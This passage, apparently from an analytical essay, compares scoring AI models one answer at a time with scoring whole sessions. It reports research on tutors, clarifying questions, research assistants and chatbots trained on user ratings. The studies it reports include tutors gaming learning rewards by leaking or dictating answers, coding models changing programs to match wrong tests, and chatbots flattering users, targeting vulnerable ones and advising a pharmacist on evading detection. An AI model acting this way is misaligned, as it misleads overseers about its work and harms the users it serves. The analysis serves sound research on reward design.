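So a scorer can reward good questions without giving credit for later turns, but only if it starts with a lot of information about the task. CLARITI's judge was given the complete bug report, including the details hidden from CLARITI. Vijayvargiya and colleagues also ran the agent on 700 incomplete reports beforehand to estimate which kinds of information most affected success. They had done much of the credit assignment before training started, as Leike and colleagues expected people to have to do under a short-sighted reward. This preparation would be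 much harder for an unfamiliar task, or one where nobody has the complete request.

### Predicting the reply instead of asking

An assistant can sometimes predict the user's objections and fix them without asking. In *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write a private draft, predict the user's reply, and revise the draft until it predicted that the user would be satisfied. The model learned to make these predictions from a simulated user's replies. It was also rewarded for task success over the whole session, with a small penalty for the user's effort.

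The method solved 79.6% of mathematics problems, compared with 74.1% for the same model trained on the session-level reward without private drafting. It also did better at coding and writing, where the simpler version stopped after its first attempt. When Zeng and colleagues kept the drafting but removed the training in prediction, scores fell on all three tasks.

The model learned to ask no clarifying questions in mathematics and very few in coding, but in writing almost a third of its actions were questions. A mathematics problem usually includes everything needed to solve it, while a request for an article leaves out much of what the user wants. When Zeng and colleagues changed the training to keep questions common, scores fell on all three tasks. Counting clarifying questions is therefore a poor way to measure what an assistant loses when its answers are scored one at a time.

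Prediction can't supply a fact that only the user knows, and Zeng and colleagues warn that revising based on a guess would make the assistant overconfident. The private drafting also selects for answers that the model expects to satisfy the user. Zeng and colleagues' simulated user could check answers against reference information, but a real user may be satisfied with a wrong answer, and the procedure could then stop revising too soon.

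## Tutoring: rewarding what the student learns

A clarifying question delays a good answer by a turn or two, but a tutor may do best never to give the answer, because the aim is for the student to solve the next problem alone. The tutor has to give enough help to keep the student from getting stuck without doing the work for them, a problem learning researchers call the assistance dilemma. Macina, Kapur and Sachan argue in *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) that ordinary chatbot training leads to too much help because it rewards immediate helpfulness.

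In one of their examples, a student has to say which of two number sequences is arithmetic, meaning that it grows by the same amount each time. Katie's adds 2 at each step and Tom's doubles. An ordinary language model explains the difference and tells the student which option to choose, and the student replies "Okay." A model trained as a tutor asks the student what the key difference is, and the student explains it. A judge who scores each reply for immediate help would probably prefer the ordinary model's explanation, which is correct and finishes the task. The tutor's question contains no information about sequences, so any benefit would appear later, in what the student can do.

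Researchers have tried rewarding the tutor based on the student's next reply, the student's success on the same problem after the dialogue, or the student's success on a new problem. The experiments also use different models and judges, so differences in their scores may not come from the reward. Each experiment still shows what its own reward encourages.

### The student's next reply

In *Training LLM-Based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025) collected four possible tutor messages at each point in a set of mathematics tutoring dialogues, one from the human tutor and three from language models. A student model predicted how likely the student's next reply was to be correct after each message. GPT-4o graded the messages for teaching quality, including whether they gave a useful hint and held back the final answer. The researchers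 weighted the two scores equally and trained an 8-billion-parameter model to prefer the messages that scored higher.

Students had a predicted 65% chance of responding correctly to the trained tutor's messages, against 49% for GPT-4o's and 45% for the human tutors'. The trained tutor's marks for teaching quality were almost the same as GPT-4o's. It raised the chance of a correct response mainly by setting smaller tasks. In one problem, Chloe buys strawberries at $50 a dozen and sells them at $30 a half dozen, and the student has to work out her profit on 50 dozen. GPT-4o worked out the profit on a half dozen and asked the student for the total profit. The trained tutor asked the student to divide $50 by 2. The student model predicted an 84% chance that the student would get that right, compared with 59% for GPT-4o's task.

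Breaking a problem into steps is often good teaching, but this reward can be as high for a step that is merely easy as for a useful one. The ministry's oracle had the same incentive to bring on easy questions, and a tutor sets the questions itself. Shortening the horizon wouldn't remove the incentive. The student model makes its prediction before any student replies, so each message already earns only its own score, which is higher when the next task is easier. The marks for teaching quality counter this incentive, but they generally fell when Scarlatos and colleagues gave more weight to predicted correctness.

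The study included no real students, so it couldn't measure whether anyone learned more. Two volunteers ranked the messages by how likely each was to draw a correct response, and the trained tutor's ranked first overall. But the volunteers barely agreed with each other. Their rank correlation was 0.06, where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means none.

### The same problem, after the dialogue

*From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues, 2025) presents TutorRL, a method that rewards a tutor model only after the dialogue ends. A 7-billion-parameter tutor discusses a mathematics problem with a simulated student for up to 16 turns. The student then tries the problem several times. The share of correct attempts is the reward for the whole session, credited equally to every tutor message without discounting. Other language models read the dialogue and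 subtract a penalty, λ, if the tutor gave away the solution or taught badly.

| Penalty (λ) | Rise in the student's success rate, in percentage points | Dialogues that gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

With no penalty, the session-level reward made the tutor give away solutions three times as often as before training. The student takes the test with the whole conversation still in view, so it can copy them. Rewarding later results alone therefore favors the easiest way to raise the later score, which here was telling the student the answer. Tutors with a low penalty also learned to give the answer in pieces, with questions such as "2+3=?", despite instructions not to.

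The penalty works, but it conflicts with the rest of the reward, so a trainer has to choose how much student success to give up. A tutor that doesn't give away answers may raise the success rate less but teach the student more, and this test can't show whether it does. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues say that measuring real learning would take a delayed test on other problems.

Other researchers have kept the multi-turn dialogue but changed what earns the reward. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *UCO*, object that a single final score makes credit assignment hard, and that a student who answers correctly may only be repeating what the tutor said. Their method scores every turn and adds up the scores with a discount factor. Part of the score depends on how much help the tutor gives. The method estimates which of five levels of help would make the simulated student most likely to succeed, then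 rewards the tutor for giving one level less, which directly counters the incentive to set easy tasks.

*PEARL* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge's marks instead of testing the student. The judge reads the whole dialogue and marks it on eight aspects of teaching, such as accuracy, adapting to the student and not leaking the answer. Training raised the tutor's mark for not leaking the answer from 41.1 to 76.5 out of 100, as scored by a separate model. This kind of reward depends on the judge recognising good teaching, since nothing checks the marks against what the student can do afterwards.

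### A new problem, without the tutor's words

Macina, who also worked on TutorRL, and colleagues developed EDUARDO, which changes the test so that the student has to solve a variant of the tutored problem. If the dialogue was about the sum of the prime factors of 85,085, the student might have to find the sum for 34,034. Both problems are solved the same way but have different answers, so copying the old answer earns nothing. During the test, the word "(hidden)" replaces everything the tutor wrote, so the student sees only its own side of the conversation.

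The student is Llama-3.1-8B, which stays fixed throughout training. It tries the new problem 16 times before the dialogue and 16 times after it. If *b* is the share it gets right before and *a* the share it gets right after, the learning gain is:

gain = (*a* − *b*) / (1 − *b*) if *a* is greater than *b*

gain = *a* − *b* otherwise

Dividing by 1 − *b* gives the improvement as a fraction of the largest improvement possible. A student who goes from 4 correct attempts out of 16 to 10 has closed half the gap to a perfect score, and so has one who goes from 8 to 12, so both dialogues have a gain of 0.5.

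The tutor earns this gain only if the dialogue meets two pass-or-fail conditions, which another language model checks:

- Everything the tutor says must be correct, and it must not confirm a student's mistake or leave one standing.
- The tutor must not hand over the solution. It fails if it states the answer before the student does, names the key method before the student has tried anything, or leaves only arithmetic to do. Putting the key step in the form of a question doesn't excuse it.

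A dialogue that fails either condition earns −0.2, however much the student improved. Otherwise, the reward is the student's gain. A positive reward is reduced if the tutor's messages or private reasoning ran too long.

Rewarding improvement gives a tutor an incentive to lower the student's starting level. Suppose a trainer measured that level after the tutor's opening message. A student who could solve half the problems reads a confusing message and can then solve only 20%. The tutor clears up the confusion, and the student returns to 50%. The formula would give a gain of (0.5 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2), or 0.375, even though the student learned nothing. EDUARDO avoids this by measuring the starting level before the dialogue begins, so the tutor can't lower it, and by never showing it to the tutor.

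A tutor rewarded for what the student learns can still game the result. During development, Macina and colleagues saw tutors state an answer and ask the student to repeat it, which put the tutor's words into the student's notes. Other tutors sent messages with no content and got credit for progress the student made unaided. The researchers read conversations to catch this behavior, had a separate judge estimate how much of the work the student did independently, and added dictating to the student as grounds for failing the correctness check.

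### How the tutors changed

To test the tutors outside their training, Macina and colleagues cut human tutoring conversations off partway through and had each model write the next message. A scoring model built to recognise good teaching compared that message with what the human teacher had written. The table shows how often the tutor model's message scored higher on two collections of conversations, MathDial and Eedi. Model sizes are in billions of parameters.

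| Model size | MathDial, before | MathDial, after | Eedi, before | Eedi, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30.2% | 78.0% | 38.7% | 72.4% |
| 9 | 38.0% | 82.2% | 56.7% | 78.0% |
| 14 | 70.2% | 71.4% | 66.3% | 67.3% |
| 27 | 82.4% | 89.2% | 84.3% | 82.3% |

On MathDial, the largest trained model beat every other tutor tested, including Gemini 3.1 Pro at 74.6%. The gains are large for the two smallest models and slight or absent elsewhere. Some of the smallest model's improvement may have little to do with teaching, because before training, 70% of its messages in the training dialogues were empty after its private reasoning used up the space. Wins are also based on a scoring model's ratings of the messages, so they don't show whether a student learned from them.

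Macina and colleagues also retrained the smallest model without the two conditions. It gave away the solution in 61% of dialogues, compared with 31% under the full reward, but the simulated learning gain was almost the same, at 0.23 without the conditions and 0.25 with them. The student did about as well on the new problem whether it had worked out the old solution or copied it, so giving away the solution no longer earned extra reward, but it wasn't penalized either. The researchers conclude that a model doesn't unlearn a behavior that carries no penalty. The conditions added that penalty, and because they didn't conflict with the learning gain, the researchers could use the same settings for every model size.

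Macina and colleagues also retrained the smallest model with the student tested on the tutored problem instead of a new one, changing nothing else. That tutor gave away the solution in 47% of dialogues, and its win rate on MathDial was 56%, compared with 78% for the full method. Its simulated gain on new problems was 0.23, again barely different from the full method's.

They ran each comparison once, on one model size, with one random seed, so another run might give somewhat different figures. The gap between 61% and 31% is wide enough that its direction would probably hold. The rates also depend on how they are measured. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B, the model they started from, gave away the solution in 29.3% of dialogues. Macina and colleagues, using a different judge and different instructions, found that the same model did so in 93%.

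The reward didn't specify any teaching techniques, so the ones that became more common show what it favoured. In the largest model, asking the student to justify an answer rose from 9.0% of the tutor's moves to 21.8%, and guiding questions rose from 23.2% to 41.4%. Explanations fell from 18.5% to 3.9%. The conditions directly penalise giving many explanations, but they don't require the tutor to ask for reasons, and it could have offered hints or analogies instead. Asking for reasons makes the student write down reasoning that it can use in the test. The training prompt may also have contributed, since it included the statement that students best remember what they put into their own words.

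### What the end of the session cuts off

Good tutors gradually withdraw their help and set work for the student to do alone, which teachers call fading. In the largest trained model, requests for independent work fell to 0% of moves. Macina and colleagues explain that fading helps over several problems, while their sessions cover only one. The model therefore gets no credit for benefits that come after the session ends, whereas a discount factor would only have reduced that credit. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by training a version on longer sessions.

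Scoring a tutor on each session causes the same loss as scoring single questions, but over a longer period, because it doesn't reward the tutor for setting work that helps the student next week.

Extending the credit to several sessions would bring back the problem of the starting level. The simulated student begins every dialogue unchanged, but a real one remembers, forgets and comes to depend on help. Suppose a trainer measured a student's level before each of two sessions and added up the gains. A student who climbs from 0 to 0.5, forgets everything and climbs to 0.5 again would earn the tutor 0.5 twice. A student who remembers the first lesson and climbs from 0.5 to 0.75 in the second would earn the tutor the same total. The tutor would get as much credit for lessons the student forgets as for lessons the student remembers, and could gain by leaving the student weak for the next session.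 It gets nothing for doing so if each session's gain counts only for that session.

A trainer could instead measure what the student knows once before the course and once at the end. That would reward the tutor for gradually withdrawing help, and the tutor would no longer benefit from having a forgetful student. But it would also give the tutor an incentive to control the student for months, and the trainer would have to work out which of several hundred messages contributed to the result.

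### A better prompt instead of a longer horizon

All these training experiments used mathematics problems and language models that simulated students. These models can make algebra mistakes, but they don't get bored or discouraged, and they can't choose to rely on the tutor to do their homework. Evidence about real students comes from a field experiment that didn't involve training the tutor.

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 to high school students practising mathematics. Their paper, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025, and an earlier version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the set-up in detail. Nearly a thousand students at a Turkish school took part in four 90-minute sessions. Some classes practised with only textbooks and notes. Others had GPT Base, a plain chat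 window, or GPT Tutor, which was told to give hints in small steps and never the full solution. Everyone then took an exam on similar problems without any help.

| | Practice score, compared with textbooks only | Exam score, compared with textbooks only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

GPT Base shows that a chatbot can give students immediate help without helping them learn. Students most often asked it for the answer, and it was right only about half the time. Bastani and colleagues found no evidence that its errors in reasoning on a practice problem lowered scores on the matching exam problem. They think students did poorly on the exam because they had been copying instead of learning. If so, a more accurate chatbot wouldn't fix the problem.

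Students who used GPT Base didn't realize they had learned less than the others, and those who used GPT Tutor thought they had done better on the exam when they hadn't. A session-level reward based on students' own ratings would not have reflected the harm, so the reward has to be based on something like the exam.

GPT Tutor's instructions avoided most of the harm without adding a reward for what the student did later, so they gave the model no new incentive to control the student. A system that has to hold back answers may therefore not need a session-level reward. Teachers already know that handing over solutions is bad for learning, and they can write that into the prompt. But for each practice problem, teachers had also supplied the correct solution, the mistakes students were likely to make and how to respond to them. As with CLARITI's questions about software bugs, people had worked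 out beforehand which replies would help. The experiment doesn't show whether withholding answers or the teachers' notes made the difference.

Macina and colleagues tested tutors on TutorMoments, a set of simulated tutoring situations, first with a plain prompt and then with one that spelled out the criteria for good teaching. Scores run from 0 to 1, and "rigour" means pressing the student for reasons.

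| Tutor | Rigour, plain prompt | Rigour, criteria in prompt | Avoiding too much help, plain prompt | Avoiding too much help, criteria in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27-billion-parameter model before training | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| The same model after EDUARDO | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.48 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.97 |

The untrained model, when given a description of good teaching, scored higher on both measures than the trained model with a plain prompt. Training still helped a little when both models had the criteria. The comparison favors prompting because the benchmark grades tutors on the same criteria that the longer prompt listed. Even so, it suggests that the untrained model could already do much of what the session-level reward taught, and that someone who can describe good teaching can get most of it with a prompt.

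The prompt didn't improve learning. Students with GPT Tutor scored more than twice as high as students with textbooks during practice, but did no better on the exam. A session-level reward might produce a tutor that does better, but nobody has shown that with real students.

A later experiment did raise exam scores, without changing the chatbot. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a five-month Python course in ten Taipei high schools. Every student had the same chatbot, which was instructed to avoid giving answers until the student had made a real effort. Half the students worked through practice problems in a fixed order, from easy to hard. For the other half, a separate program chose the difficulty of each problem.

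That program estimates what the student knows from their coding attempts and the quality of their chatbot conversations. It then simulates many possible sequences of problems a limited number of steps ahead, picks the one with the best predicted performance, assigns its first problem and starts again. Among the 770 students in the analysis, those whose problems the program chose scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam taken without AI. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, *How Personalized AI Tutors Can Help Students Learn*, Chung said that students often don't know what to ask, so a tutor that only answers questions can't help them much.

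Here the program rewarded for the student's progress across problems can choose only among four levels of difficulty. It can gain by influencing the student, but it can't write a misleading hint, flatter them or discourage them from working alone. The low-bandwidth oracle also relies on a short list of permitted outputs. The chatbot can say anything, but it isn't rewarded for what happens on the next problem. This arrangement recovers some of the benefit that a single-problem session leaves out, though only the part that comes from choosing the right exercise. The chatbot's prompt still determines when it stops helping.

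## Research help over many steps

A research project can take hundreds of steps. How much single-question scoring reduces a system's capability depends on whether the system takes those steps alone before it answers or with a researcher who keeps asking new questions.

### Long answers and long exchanges

Scoring an AI one question at a time still rewards planning ahead within a question, however long the work takes. Suppose a mathematician asks an oracle for a proof. The oracle works for six hours, testing lemmas, running programs to look for counterexamples and abandoning most of its ideas, and then returns a proof that a computer can check. All of this counts as one answer. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a common set-up for training on such work, in which the system gets its only reward at the end of the run. That reward credits the whole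 run, including a lemma from the first hour that makes the proof possible in the sixth.

Suppose a biologist wants to know why some of her cell cultures die early. She asks the oracle for a study design, runs a pilot, and returns with puzzling results and another question. The oracle's first answer could tell her to log the temperature of every dish, which is a nuisance but would let the oracle explain the deaths three questions later. Like the legal chatbot's clarifying question, this advice gets no credit under single-question scoring unless the scorer already sees why temperature might matter.

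A model can do less in a single answer when the request leaves out information it needs. In *SWEET-RL*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave models a short description of a Python function and left out details that only a simulated colleague knew. When Llama-3.1-8B had to answer at once, its function passed every test 6.9% of the time. With up to ten exchanges, its success rate rose to 22.4%, and GPT-4o's rose from 16.2% to 40.4%. Without those exchanges, the models could only have guessed the missing details, however long they worked on the answer.

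The designer also decides what counts as one answer. Some agents have a tool for asking the user questions while they work. If the designer scores the whole run as one answer, the user's replies fall inside the scored unit, so the agent has a control incentive over them and the reward is actually session-level.

### A session score for scientific conversations

In *CollabSciReM*, Gaddipati, Rabby and Auer (2026) adapted CollabLLM's multiturn-aware reward to conversations about planning research. They used GPT-4o-mini to generate about 8,600 conversations from 700 research questions and the methods that real papers had used to answer them. GPT-5-mini then scored each reply in light of up to four turns of the conversation that followed. They trained models with 3 to 8 billion parameters to prefer the conversations with higher scores.

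The score is a weighted sum:

| Part | Weights |
|---|---|
| Usefulness | accuracy 1.3, completeness 0.9, clarity 0.4, interactivity 0.3 |
| Rigour | justification 0.8, logical flow 0.6, novelty 0.3 |
| Structure and length | format 0.2, minus 0.4 for every 1,000 tokens |

The judge scores accuracy as 0 or 1 and every other quality as 0, 0.5 or 1. Raising the justification score by half a point adds 0.4 to the overall score, which is a net gain only if it takes fewer than 1,000 extra tokens.

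Gaddipati and colleagues compared these models with others they trained on the same conversations using CollabLLM's original reward, which covers accuracy, interactivity and length. Both rewards score sessions, and the researchers trained no version on single replies. The comparison therefore tests the effect of changing what is scored, but not what the longer horizon added.

The content of the score did matter. Another language model compared four-turn conversations on 300 papers not used in training, and it chose the science-aware version more often for all four models. For Llama-3.1-8B, where both versions wrote equally long replies, the win rate was 65.3%. In a blind study, 25 people with advanced degrees rated the science-aware model 0.56 points higher for novelty, on a five-point scale, than a version trained only for accuracy and interactivity. They judged 52% of its responses free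 of hallucinations, compared with 44% for the other version and 40% for the original model.

The science-aware version tied with one of the original models and lost to the other three, with win rates between 33.5% and 45.5%. The original models wrote 1.6 to 3.1 times as much, and Gaddipati and colleagues suspect that the judge favoured longer answers. Training raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on GPQA-D, a set of difficult science questions, from 22.6% to 31.7%. But its success rate on MINT, where a model has five turns to solve a problem, fell from 47.1% to 36.9%. A version trained without the structure and length terms scored 48.3% on MINT but used almost five times as many tokens. The pressure to be brief probably caused much of the loss, so a session-level reward can make a model worse at multi-turn work if one of its terms is badly set.

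This reward also gives the assistant an incentive to influence the researcher's next few messages. The completeness score depends on how fully the assistant covers what she asks, so an assistant could raise it by nudging her towards narrower questions. Gaddipati and colleagues didn't look for this. The accuracy score is based on a reference answer, but no one runs the planned studies, so the rigour scores depend on how the plan reads to the judge.

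### What credit for the whole task adds

Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UserRL*, came closer to comparing horizons directly. They trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on five kinds of task with a simulated user, including planning a trip and uncovering the twist in a story. When each turn earned only its own reward, training collapsed. They attribute this to the many useful turns, such as clarifying questions, that earn no immediate reward. They left this version out of their main experiments and did not report a score for it.

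The arithmetic behind this result may have exaggerated the problem with single-question scoring. Qian and colleagues' formula, as written, compares each turn's reward with the average score of whole conversations. If conversations average 1 point, a turn that earns 0.3 counts as a failure, even if it was the best possible reply. A fairer test would compare each reply with other replies at the same point in the conversation, as the document-editing experiment in CollabLLM did.

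Among the versions that trained successfully, those scored with a discounted sum over the session did better than those scored with a plain sum. The 8-billion-parameter model averaged 0.565 with discounting and 0.508 without, and the smaller model averaged 0.527 and 0.466. Discounting favours conversations that make progress early. One of the five training tasks was persuasion, where success means that the user's attitude has changed, so on that task the session-level reward was designed to encourage the model to steer the user.

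In Zhou and colleagues' programming task, the reward comes only at the end and depends on whether the function passes its tests. Training Llama-3.1-8B to prefer whole conversations that ended better raised its success rate to 34.4%. Their own method, SWEET-RL, raised it to 40.4%. SWEET-RL first uses pairs of conversations, one with a better ending than the other, to train a critic, a second model that scores individual turns. The critic is given the correct function, which the assistant doesn't have. The assistant then produces 16 possible replies at each turn and is trained to prefer those the critic scores in the top half.

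The extra 6 points come from better credit assignment, not from a change in horizon length. The critic learned from final results, so its score for a turn predicts how much that turn will help later. Without access to the correct function, the method reached only 31.2%, less than training on whole conversations. Zhou and colleagues also tried using an ordinary language model to judge each turn. It helped a little, but length and formatting easily distracted it, even though it also had access to the correct function.

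Once the critic is trained, the assistant's training needs no further replies from the user, so the assistant can't raise its score by influencing what the user says next. It could still learn to steer users if steering had preceded success in the recorded conversations, because the critic would have learned to score steering highly.

Scoring single steps seems to reduce capability very little in one kind of coding. In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models to repair programs over several attempts, with one failed test as feedback each time. They cut recorded conversations off partway through, had the model write only the next program, and rewarded it by the share of hidden tests that program passed. After three rounds of feedback, their version of Qwen3 8B solved 34.9% of a set of recent problems, compared with 30.5% and 33.1% for two versions that other researchers had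 trained on whole conversations. The training data differed, so Chen and colleagues don't claim that single-step scoring caused the lead.

Their explanation for why it works at all is a property called one-step recoverability, which they take from *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards* (2025). For a model that plays perfectly from then on, the cost of submitting program a in situation s is

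cost = max R(s, a′) − R(s, a)

where R is the share of tests passed and the maximum is over all the programs a′ that the model could have written. A bad program loses points on that attempt and on no other, because the model can replace the whole thing next time. If that holds, doing the best at every step is also the best plan overall.

The biologist's study can't be recovered in this way, because if she doesn't log the temperatures during the pilot, no later answer can restore them. Chen and colleagues accept the same limit for code, where a model that lacks information or has misunderstood the problem may be unable to recover in one step. Their task also avoids the difficulty that clarifying questions raise, since every attempt is a complete answer with its own score.

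### Crediting a question with what it reveals

A question has no test to pass, but it can teach the system something, and a trainer can measure that straight away. Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, did this with the game of Twenty Questions. Their method, ΔBelief-RL, checks after each reply how probable the model considers the secret word. If *b*ₜ is that probability after question t, then

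ΔBeliefₜ = log *b*ₜ − log *b*ₜ₋₁

and the reward for the question is

rₜ = outcome + λ × max(ΔBeliefₜ, 0) − penalties

The penalties cover repeated or malformed questions and the number of turns. λ worked best at 0.1, where a question that raises the probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 earns a bonus of about 0.23. Winning the game adds 2 to the reward for every question in it. Training collapsed when Auzina and colleagues set λ to 0.5 or more.

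The table gives the share of games won on secret words that the models had not seen in training.

| Training | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating example games | 10.0% | 13.3% |
| Then rewarding the outcome | 16.5% | 24.4% |
| Then rewarding outcome and belief (ΔBelief-RL) | 24.8% | 33.7% |

DeepSeek-V3.2, with 670 billion parameters but no training on the game, won 14.4% of its games. The skill also carried over to other tasks. In a customer-service test where the model had to find out what was wrong with a product, the larger ΔBelief-RL model beat the outcome-only version by 11 percentage points.

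These results don't isolate the per-question reward, because every question also gets credit for the outcome, but an earlier experiment by Auzina and colleagues does. They had models suggest eight questions at each turn, simulated the reply to each, and picked the question that most increased the probability of the secret word. All three models they tried succeeded more often, even though they chose each question based only on the next reply. This method can't work in practice, since it requires knowing the secret, but in this game a question's immediate effect evidently accounts for much of its long-term value.

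Twenty Questions suits the method unusually well because the secret never changes and almost any honest reply narrows the possibilities immediately. By contrast, advice to log temperatures would not change any beliefs on the day the biologist received it. The trainer also has to know the right answer in advance, which rules out open research questions. Auzina and colleagues warn that training towards one reference answer may narrow the model's output when several solutions would work.

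As for control, the belief bonus depends only on the user's next reply. This prevents a model from gaining extra reward by confusing itself and then recovering. It could do that if each question also earned the bonuses of later ones, because the bonus doesn't fall below zero when the model becomes less sure. Under ΔBelief-RL, the confusing question earns no belief bonus. The outcome reward also depends on later turns, but in this game the model can earn it only by naming the word.

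*InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for a known answer. It compares the probability of the model's next action after seeing the user's reply with the probability of that action when "No information found" replaces the reply. The bigger the difference, the more credit the question gets. The method adds this credit to the score for the final outcome, and gives it more weight when a group of attempts all end about equally well or badly, since the model can then learn little from the outcome. It outperformed training on whole-conversation scores by 14% to 16% on tasks that included collaborative coding.

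But a reply can change what a model does without helping. A model that repeated the user's words would score well on this measure, because the model could hardly have predicted them. Kong and colleagues found that high scores mostly went to exchanges relevant to the task, and they prove that success requires a minimum amount of information. For example, to identify one of eight equally likely aims without error, a model needs replies that convey at least as much information as three yes-or-no answers. Gathering that much doesn't guarantee success, so the method still needs the final outcome.

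### What a long answer can hide

When the oracle spends six hours on a proof and is scored on that one answer, it can still benefit from planning ahead, and it isn't rewarded for controlling what the mathematician asks next. But the reward covers everything the oracle does in those six hours, and the scorer may look only at the final result.

*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines how training that rewards only the final result affects individual steps. The researchers put a 4-billion-parameter model and a trained copy of it into the same situations and compared their next actions. The trained copy did better in only 46.8% of programming situations and 42.8% of those in FrozenLake, a game about crossing ice. When the researchers inserted a mistake just beforehand, those figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7%. After such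 a mistake, the trained copy completed 38.5% of the programming tasks, compared with 22.9% for the original.

Training had mainly taught the model to recover from errors. On the programming tasks, the reward for the final result rose by 0.331 during training while the average score for individual steps fell by 0.097. Anyone watching only the final reward would have seen steady improvement. The trained model's advantage shrank when few steps were allowed, and on some tasks it disappeared or reversed. Zhu and colleagues worry most about actions that an agent can't undo, such as financial transactions or changes to a database.

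Rewarding each step as well as the final result helped in FrozenLake, where a computer can calculate the exact value of every move. On a test of tool use with no such calculation, the step-level methods did about as well as rewarding the result alone. Shorter units don't prevent reward hacking either. Chen and colleagues gave their models some tests with wrong answers and counted how often a model changed its program to match those answers. For Qwen3 8B, the count rose from 229 before training to 855 after, even though each program earned only its own score. Adding wrong tests to the training data reduced the count to 85.

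The computer checks every line of the mathematician's finished proof, so mistakes along the way hardly matter. The biologist's data analysis has no such check. If the oracle makes 200 choices about which measurements to exclude and how to adjust them, and each has a 1% chance of being wrong in a way she won't notice, the chance of at least one such error is about 87%. An oracle rewarded for a striking result also has a reason to make the choices that produce one, all within one answer. Splitting the analysis into ten answers would let her inspect each part, but the oracle would then get no credit for an early choice that makes a later part easier.

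## Training on users' ratings: manipulation within a single answer

An oracle can also have an incentive to mislead within a single answer when the person asking the question also scores the answer, as when a chatbot learns from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In a causal influence diagram, one arrow runs from the reply to the user's beliefs and feelings, and another runs from those to the rating. Both arrows lie within a single turn, so the chatbot has a control incentive over the user's beliefs even when γ is 0.

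### Flattery in one turn

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots on ratings from simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training and rarely gave harmful advice. In each round, a language model played a new set of users and rated each of the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the chatbot to favour the thumbs-up replies over the thumbs-down ones, then began another round with the updated chatbot.

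In two of the four settings, the chatbot replied only once, so they are pure cases of single-question scoring. In one, users told a therapy chatbot about an urge to drink, gamble or steal, and rated it higher if it supported them. In the other, they asked political questions that revealed their own opinions. Within a few rounds, the chatbot learned to encourage the urges and to agree strongly with the opinions, however extreme. When a pharmacist with a gambling habit talked about taking medicine from work to sell, it called her plan clever and advised her on avoiding detection.

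Single-question scoring removes the reward for shaping what these users ask next, but the chatbot is still rewarded for pleasing or deceiving them in its current answer. The chatbot's replies varied at random, some slightly more indulgent than others, and training reinforced the ones that users liked, so the chatbot didn't have to plan anything.

The researchers designed these users to reward bad advice, so the experiment can't show how often real people would do so. It shows what happens when a model is trained on such ratings. Adding safety examples didn't help much, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. The same harmful behaviour emerged in the Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

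Something similar happened with ChatGPT in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Because the update changed several things at once, we can't isolate the effect of the ratings. OpenAI released it partly because users in a small trial had liked it, overruling expert testers who thought it felt slightly off. The company began withdrawing the update within days.

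### Singling out vulnerable users

Most people would probably not reward a therapist for recommending drugs, so Williams and colleagues made only some of the therapy users easy to exploit and gave the chatbot notes on each user's character. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful urges, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It scored the same as the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

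The chatbot could also learn to exploit vulnerable users when the notes didn't describe them as gullible. In a follow-up where half the users were vulnerable, the only clue was the user's favourite colour, which was red for vulnerable users and blue for the rest. The chatbot learned to exploit this difference even faster.

When the user's opening message barely hinted at vulnerability, the chatbot struggled to tell vulnerable users from others in one-turn conversations but did so easily with two turns. When the opening messages were identical, it still learned to use the rest of the conversation, and gave harmful replies to 75% of vulnerable users and 20% of the others. Single-question scoring would give the first reply no credit for drawing the user out. But the second reply could still exploit whatever the user had revealed, because the chatbot reads the whole conversation before it answers.

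Paid raters are harder to target in this way because the chatbot usually knows nothing about them. It can learn only the tricks that work on raters in general.

### When a second turn adds to the harm

In a third setting, simulated users asked whether to try something risky, such as smoking or online gambling. After the chatbot's first reply, each user either tried it or didn't, and the conversation continued. Users who tried it enjoyed it and tended to give higher ratings afterwards. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and far more users took the risk.

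The score for these conversations was the average over both turns, so the first reply earned credit for a rating that came after the user had acted. This is steering, and single-question scoring would remove that credit. Williams and colleagues admit that it is unrealistic for harmful choices to lead to better ratings so reliably, but some real users might enjoy a first bet and thank the chatbot for it.

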